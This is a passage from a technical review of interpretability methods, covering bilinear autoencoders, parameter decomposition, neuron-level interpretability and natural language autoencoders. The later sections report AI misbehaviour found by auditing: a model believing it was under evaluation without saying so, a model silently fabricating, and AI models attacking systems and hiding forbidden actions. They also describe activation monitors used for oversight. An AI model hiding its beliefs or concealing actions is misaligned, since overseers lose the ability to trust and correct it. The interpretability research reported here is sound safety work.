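equals the squared radius at every point, so one latent can detect the whole circle. Dooms and Gauderis introduced the approach in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025). A later paper, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), reports that it finds low-dimensional manifolds in language models without grouping latents afterwards. The subspace it recovers is stable, but the individual atoms still disagree. One cost is that products don't add: if two features contribute $a$ and $b$ to a response, squaring it gives $a^2 + 2ab + b^2$, and the middle term belongs to neither feature. The later paper also leaves it to future work to remove these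 latents and measure the effect on the model.

A mixture of factor analysers divides the activation space into regions. In *From Directions to Regions* (2026), each region $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$ and its own few directions of variation, the columns of $W_k$. An activation from that region is

$$x = \mu_k + W_k f + \text{noise}$$

This model allows several dimensions per region but assumes that each activation comes from one region, so it doesn't treat an activation as a sum of separate features. To represent ten colours and ten shapes, it needs either a region for each of the 100 combinations or ten colour regions that each contain a copy of the shapes.

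On Fel and colleagues' artificial sums, this kind of model explained only 38% of a feature's contribution on average. When they kept its subspaces but added the subspaces' contributions together, the figure rose to 88%. The model had found useful subspaces but combined them in the wrong way for this data. If real activations are less additive, the result could be different.

Dalili and Mahdavi tried a related method on GPT-2, using 256 regions that each have their own 16-dimensional subspace. Projecting each activation onto up to 16 of these subspaces explained 84.0% of the variance, compared with 74.5% for a single fixed subspace of 256 dimensions. Both methods use at most 256 dimensions per activation, but the local method selects them from 4,096 directions, so it would probably explain more variance even if the regions didn't correspond to anything the model uses.

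Methods that use the order of tokens change a different assumption. An ordinary autoencoder's loss is a sum over separate tokens, so shuffling the tokens after computing their activations would not change it. Lubana, Rager and Hindupur (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that this amounts to assuming that concepts at different positions are independent. They found that language model activations use more dimensions as a text goes on, and that the correlations between concepts depend on context. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part predictable from the context and a part that is new. It requires an additional model of the context, and the predictable part still has to be interpreted. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also uses the order of tokens.

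This approach could help with dense latents that track the current topic or the position in a text, since both are largely predictable from earlier tokens. But it doesn't test whether features have more than one dimension, because the new part could still consist entirely of single directions.

### Does the network use the extra dimensions?

A unit with several dimensions will fit better even if the network doesn't use those dimensions as a single variable. For example, a two-dimensional group could show Llama's weekdays as a ring, even though experiments by Gupta and colleagues suggest that Llama has no continuous weekday variable. One six-dimensional SASA group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons. It could represent a single variable for time, or it could just have enough dimensions to hold several related features.

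Dalili and Mahdavi intervened on SASA groups in Mistral 7B. In prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on", they removed the weekday group's subspace at the word "Monday", and the total probability of the seven weekday names fell from 90.0% to 45.2%. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. In the same test with months, the total probability of the month names fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. In prompts that named no weekday, adding the weekday group's average vector at twice its usual strength raised the total probability of the weekday names from 5.0% to 80.1%.

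These results show that later layers use the contents of the group to predict a weekday or a month. But the score sums the probabilities of all seven days or all twelve months, so it doesn't test whether the position inside the group determines which one the model names. The drop would be about the same if the subspace contained seven separate features. Steering in image generators is similarly inconclusive. Fel and colleagues changed the coordinates of blocks in SDXL and obtained different kinds of pretzels, hats and cups of coffee, but a block that combined several separate features could also produce such variety.

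A better experiment would change only the coordinates inside one group, at an early layer, and keep their overall length fixed. Replacing March's coordinates with June's should change the answer to "two months after March" from May to August. Moving the coordinates gradually from one observed value to another should produce intermediate results if the network has a continuous variable, or a sudden switch if it has separate features. If the group matters as a unit, editing it should also work better than editing the same number of coordinates from an ordinary dictionary.

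The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku would be a good test case, because Gurnee and colleagues already know how attention heads rotate the curve that represents it. A dictionary of groups should place the whole curve in one group of about six dimensions, and rotating the coordinates inside that group should make the model act as if it had more or less room left on the line.

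## Is reconstructing activations the wrong target?

A dictionary of groups, like a dictionary of single atoms, learns by reconstructing activations. Some researchers think this is the real mistake. An activation affects what a network does only through the layers that take it as input, and the reconstruction loss does not depend on those layers. If these researchers are right, better training and wider atoms can improve the description of the activations without explaining the network.

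### Features of the activations and features of the model

In January 2025, researchers at Apollo Research argued that decomposing a single layer's activations in isolation will probably yield features of the activations instead of features of the model. Features of the activations are the units that describe the activations most briefly, while features of the model are the units it computes with. The researchers suggested defining the model's features as the units that give the simplest graph, where each node is a unit and each line connects a unit to one it helps compute. They gave four reasons to expect the two kinds of feature to differ.

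Activations carry patterns from the data whether or not the network uses them. For example, a network might compute a function of two numbers, $x$ and $y$, that always fall on a complicated curve in its data. Even if the network processes the two numbers separately and nothing in it depends on the curve, a dictionary trained on its activations will use atoms to represent the curve. GPT-2 may be a real example. It arranges the weekdays in a circle but can't do calendar arithmetic, though it may use the circle for something else.

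Even where a network does use a curve, it may divide the curve differently than a sparse autoencoder does. The Apollo researchers imagined a curve in ten dimensions that a sparse autoencoder covers with 500 atoms. In their example, later layers respond to only 100 directions, which are packed closely along the parts of the curve that matter for the task and spread thinly elsewhere. The activations alone don't show which parts matter.

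Combinations of features raise the same difficulty, since an autoencoder may learn "blue square" where the network handles colour and shape separately. The Apollo researchers conceded that an autoencoder will learn the parts when they give the sparser description. But the sparsest dictionary need not consist of the units the network itself uses.

Computation also leaves by-products. Suppose a layer has to compute the absolute value of $x$ using two ReLU neurons:

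$$h = (\text{ReLU}(x),\ \text{ReLU}(-x)), \qquad |x| = h_1 + h_2$$

The hidden activation $h$ is $(3, 0)$ when $x = 3$ and $(0, 3)$ when $x = -3$. A sparse autoencoder trained on $h$ can use the atoms $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which reconstruct every activation exactly with one active latent. The latents have clear descriptions, "$x$ is positive" and "$x$ is negative". But the next layer depends only on the sum of the two entries, which is 3 in both cases. In the Apollo researchers' example, ten neurons together approximate $x^2$, and only one direction out of ten matters. In a more realistic version, 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions, with ten neurons for each function and heavy overlap between these groups. The surplus directions would all seem related to some task, so nobody would notice that the decomposition had failed.

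In the absolute-value example, the gradient of the output with respect to $h$ is $(1, 1)$ on every input, so a method that used gradients would find the right direction immediately. Several replies to the argument made this kind of point, citing end-to-end training and transcoders, which learn to predict a layer's output from its input through a sparse set of latents. The Apollo researchers thought these methods were an improvement but doubted that any of them addressed all four problems. A transcoder for a layer that only rotates a plane would still tile any curve the data traced in that plane. They also said that anyone who needs the rest of the network to find its features has already conceded the argument.

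Another reply was that the mismatch may do little harm. "Red square" and "red circle" together cover every red thing in the example, so their combined effect on later layers equals the effect of "red", and a reader still learns which concepts the model represents, even if the model divides them differently. The Apollo researchers answered that the same argument would also defend using the raw coordinates of the activation. The coordinates reconstruct the activation perfectly and every feature is some combination of them, but a decomposition is meant to find the combinations that the network uses.

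The argument shows what can happen, but its proponents agreed that it doesn't prove that work on activations must fail. End-to-end autoencoders preserve GPT-2 small's predictions with far fewer active latents than ordinary autoencoders, which is some evidence that the argument describes real dictionaries. None of this counts against the sparse linear dictionary assumption, because the blue square and the absolute value are both exact sparse sums of directions. They show that several sparse dictionaries can fit the same activations and that choosing between them requires looking at the later layers.

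### Splitting the weights

Apollo's researchers proposed decomposing the network's weights as well as, or instead of, its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, carried this out on a small language model, in work led from Goodfire. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each piece measures the incoming activation's component along $V_c$ and adds a proportional amount of $U_c$ to the matrix's output. A matrix can be split into more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition.

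Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements. The pieces must add up to the original weights, with a leftover term for any difference. Each piece should be simple, and as few as possible should matter on any one input. Removing any selection of the pieces that don't matter on that input, wholly or in part, should leave the output the same.

The method has gone through three versions. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition gave every component as many parameters as the whole network, which made it impractical for large models. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition split the matrices into the smaller pieces described above and trained a separate network to predict the importance $g_c$ of each piece on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). To check the predictions, it multiplied each piece by a random number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1 and compared the output with the original. The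 2026 version, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), also searches for the values of $m_c$ that change the output most. It adds a penalty on pieces that are important on many inputs, which makes it less likely to merge unrelated mechanisms into one piece.

Testing combinations matters because two pieces may cancel. If one raises an output by 5 and the other lowers it by 5, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. VPD therefore has to count both as important.

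The same rule discourages splitting. For example, a matrix might pass a plane through unchanged. Two pieces, one for each axis, can do this for every input, but both are important on most inputs. A decomposition could reduce this to one important piece per input by using twelve pieces that point in evenly spaced directions and marking only the nearest as important. For an input along one of the twelve directions, that piece alone gives the correct output. But the output must also stay correct when the other eleven pieces, and the leftover term that makes the pieces sum to the matrix, take any value between off and fully on. With all twelve pieces on and the leftover term off, the output is six times the correct size. A sparse autoencoder doesn't have to meet this requirement, so it benefits from covering the plane with many directions.

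Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces across 24 matrices. About 10,000 were used, and an average of 205 were important at each token. They then trained VPD with between half and four times as many pieces available. By a stricter count, the number used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and neither sparsity nor reconstruction changed much. Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all their latents, regardless of how many they had.

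The important pieces alone reproduce the model's behaviour only roughly. The original model's prediction loss is 2.71. With all the pieces switched on and the leftover term excluded, the loss is 2.72, but with only the important pieces it is between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model reached that level after 8 to 12% of its training. The corresponding figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder was 10%, but that autoencoder replaced only one layer, whereas VPD replaces nearly the whole model. The two models are too different for a close comparison.

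Robustness to removal is also limited. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination of removals, the KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities have moved, was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, and the predictions had almost no relation to the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible attack, but it is unclear how much failure is acceptable. VPD balanced sparsity and prediction loss better than transcoders under the usual training objectives, but this advantage disappeared when all the methods trained on the same objective.

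The method's main advantage over dictionaries seems to be in analysing attention. Models often spread one attention behaviour over several heads. VPD found a pair of pieces, one for queries and one for keys, that directs attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced that attention. The two pieces were important on 97% and nearly 100% of tokens. Like Gemma's dense latents, they suggest that some of what a model does isn't sparse.

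Parameter decomposition also assumes sparsity, but in mechanisms rather than activations. It assumes that a network is modular, so that different inputs use different parts of the weights. Each piece also reads only one direction and writes only one, so a mechanism with several dimensions needs several pieces, and researchers must then work out which pieces belong together. Bushnaq and colleagues provide a clustering method for this but rarely used it. They also saw signs that some pieces served two unrelated purposes, one when the incoming activation pointed along $V_c$, the direction the piece reads, and another when it pointed the opposite way.

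VPD's steady number of pieces is good evidence that the target matters, because transcoder features kept splitting on the same network. It isn't evidence against the assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions, since VPD could give the same result on a model whose activations are exactly that. Decomposing the weights Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters would be a more revealing test, because a few pieces should be enough to describe how the attention heads rotate the curve. Nobody seems to have decomposed the weights of such a large model.

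### Back to neurons

Interpretability researchers first studied neurons, the hidden units in a network's feed-forward layers. Many gave up on them because a single neuron often responded to seemingly unrelated inputs, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation was superposition, which learned dictionaries were meant to undo.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire helped establish that explanation and now rejects it. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) argues that the field misread its main evidence, which came from an early image model called InceptionV1. One well-known neuron in that model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed V shape, because it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes suppress it. A car detector in the model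 also seemed to spread its information over several dog neurons so that later neurons could retrieve it. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination and that he knows of no other published circuit like it.

Cammarata blames InceptionV1's confusing late layers on its architecture and on weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, he found 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of mixing unrelated ones. This fits Prieto and colleagues' finding that a network with too few dimensions represents related words with overlapping directions.

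Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. He thinks many apparent mixtures come from a neuron branching out during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

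In 2023, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Only 5,203 of these explanations, or 1.7%, captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Cammarata has since re-examined 500 of that model's neurons and now thinks that about 70% have one main meaning, the Hindustan Times reports. Better tools explain some of the difference, but the two figures also use different standards, since a neuron can have one main meaning even if no short explanation predicts most of its activity.

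*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, tests the descriptions more directly in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks. A judge that saw only a neuron's description could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy, but this is an easy test because random text seldom resembles what the neuron responds to. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron that such a simulation could repair. The simulation covered only strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

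In a related post on Anthropic's alignment blog, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds the token "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Facts involved many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

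*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* uses neurons to steer models and detect harmful text. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders have also done worse than such classifiers, so good units don't necessarily make the best detector.

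Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thought Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose, and several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. The Hindustan Times adds the worry that someone may understand part of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee that nothing is missing. In Nanda's deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks.

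The objection about definitions is hard to dismiss, because a sufficiently abstract description can cover almost any set of inputs. But some odd-looking neurons do have a single function. Feucht and colleagues describe a neuron in Llama that fires for both 06:00 and 16:00, which makes sense because its response repeats with a period of ten. The same example supports Nanda's worry about completeness, since Llama adds using 28 such neurons, and studying only one wouldn't explain how.

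### Does a clean neuron remove the need for a dictionary?

A feed-forward layer's output is exactly

$$y = \sum_i a_i w_i$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is the fixed vector that it writes. This is the formula of a linear dictionary, and it has no residual, because it is how the network computes the output. Additivity and one-dimensionality therefore hold for this part of the network by construction. What remains to establish is whether few neurons matter on each token and whether people can understand them.

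Tigges and colleagues found that they could zero the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts while raising the prediction loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. That is roughly 4,600 neurons in each of the largest model's 62 layers. Sparse autoencoders usually have tens or hundreds of active latents per layer, although their reconstructions often raise the prediction loss by more. A single behaviour may depend on far fewer neurons, since researchers at Transluce showed in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be sparse and faithful.

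Clean neurons would not eliminate superposition either. Polysemanticity is a property of individual neurons, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating the two. If a layer had more features than neurons, some neurons would have to represent several features, so clean neurons are evidence against superposition within the hidden layer. But most sparse autoencoders in the language-model experiments work on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, each layer has 3,072 neurons that write into a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so the directions they write along can't all be at right angles to each other.

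The residual stream therefore still needs an overcomplete list of directions, meaning one with more directions than the stream has dimensions. But researchers may not have to learn this list, because the network's weights already contain one. The list in the weights would leave out what the attention heads and token embeddings contribute, and it would use many more active units than a learned dictionary. The neuron findings are thus a reason to doubt that sparse autoencoders are necessary. They are not evidence against additivity or one-dimensional features, and they count against sparsity only to the extent that the models need thousands of neurons at once.

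### Translating activations into text

A natural language autoencoder replaces a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of directions with ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, introduced the method. It uses two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer learns to turn an activation into a text description, and the reconstructor learns to turn that text back into the activation. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original.

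The method uses text instead of dictionary atoms, but its target is still to reconstruct activations. This training doesn't require the text to describe what later layers use, so the Apollo researchers' objection still applies. However, a sentence can express some things better than a list of latents can. For example, it can distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" and give a temperature without dividing the scale among a dozen latents.

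Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on three Claude models and found that the explanations became more informative during training. For instance, they included a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from context. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the explanations revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers corroborated the audit findings with other methods. On a benchmark in which automated agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to the explanations outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data.

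The explanations also contain made-up details. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that they contain verifiably false claims about the text the model has read, at a rate that does not fall with training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training makes the explanations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. A plausible reason is that training rewards details for bringing the reconstruction closer to the activation, whether or not they are true.

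Chen blames scoring the text by how well it recovers a single activation. Suppose an activation is one number. One description fits activations of $-1$ and $1$ equally often. Another fits $0$ three-quarters of the time, and $-2$ and $2$ an eighth of the time each. For both descriptions, the best single guess is $0$ and the average squared error is $1$, so both earn the same reward even though they carry different information. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description. On three families of open models, it kept the gains in usefulness while slowing the growth of unsupported claims.

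In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims in another way, with extensions such as giving the verbalizer activations from several layers and positions. Their auditing tests include catching a model that has silently fabricated something. Scores on every test rose early in training, but some fell with longer training. Reconstruction seems no better a guide here than it was for dictionaries.

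The success of these explanations doesn't count against the sparse linear dictionary assumption, because the reconstructor is a whole language model that could turn text into a sparse sum of directions as easily as into a curve. For now, natural language autoencoders are a different tool from sparse autoencoders, more useful to an auditor who wants leads to check than to a researcher who needs a precise account of a mechanism.

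### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, and this aim motivated much of the work on sparse autoencoders. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December that the team had moved towards research that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving tractable. Tools that do this translation now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

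Several of Lindsey's reasons are unrelated to how activations are built. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less about it. AI models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were representing at the time. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda and his colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

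These decisions reflect the slow progress of full decomposition, including the faults of sparse autoencoders. But a lab that needs working monitors within 18 months could reasonably make the same choice even if every activation were a sparse sum of directions, because finding the right directions and tracing how they interact might still take too long.
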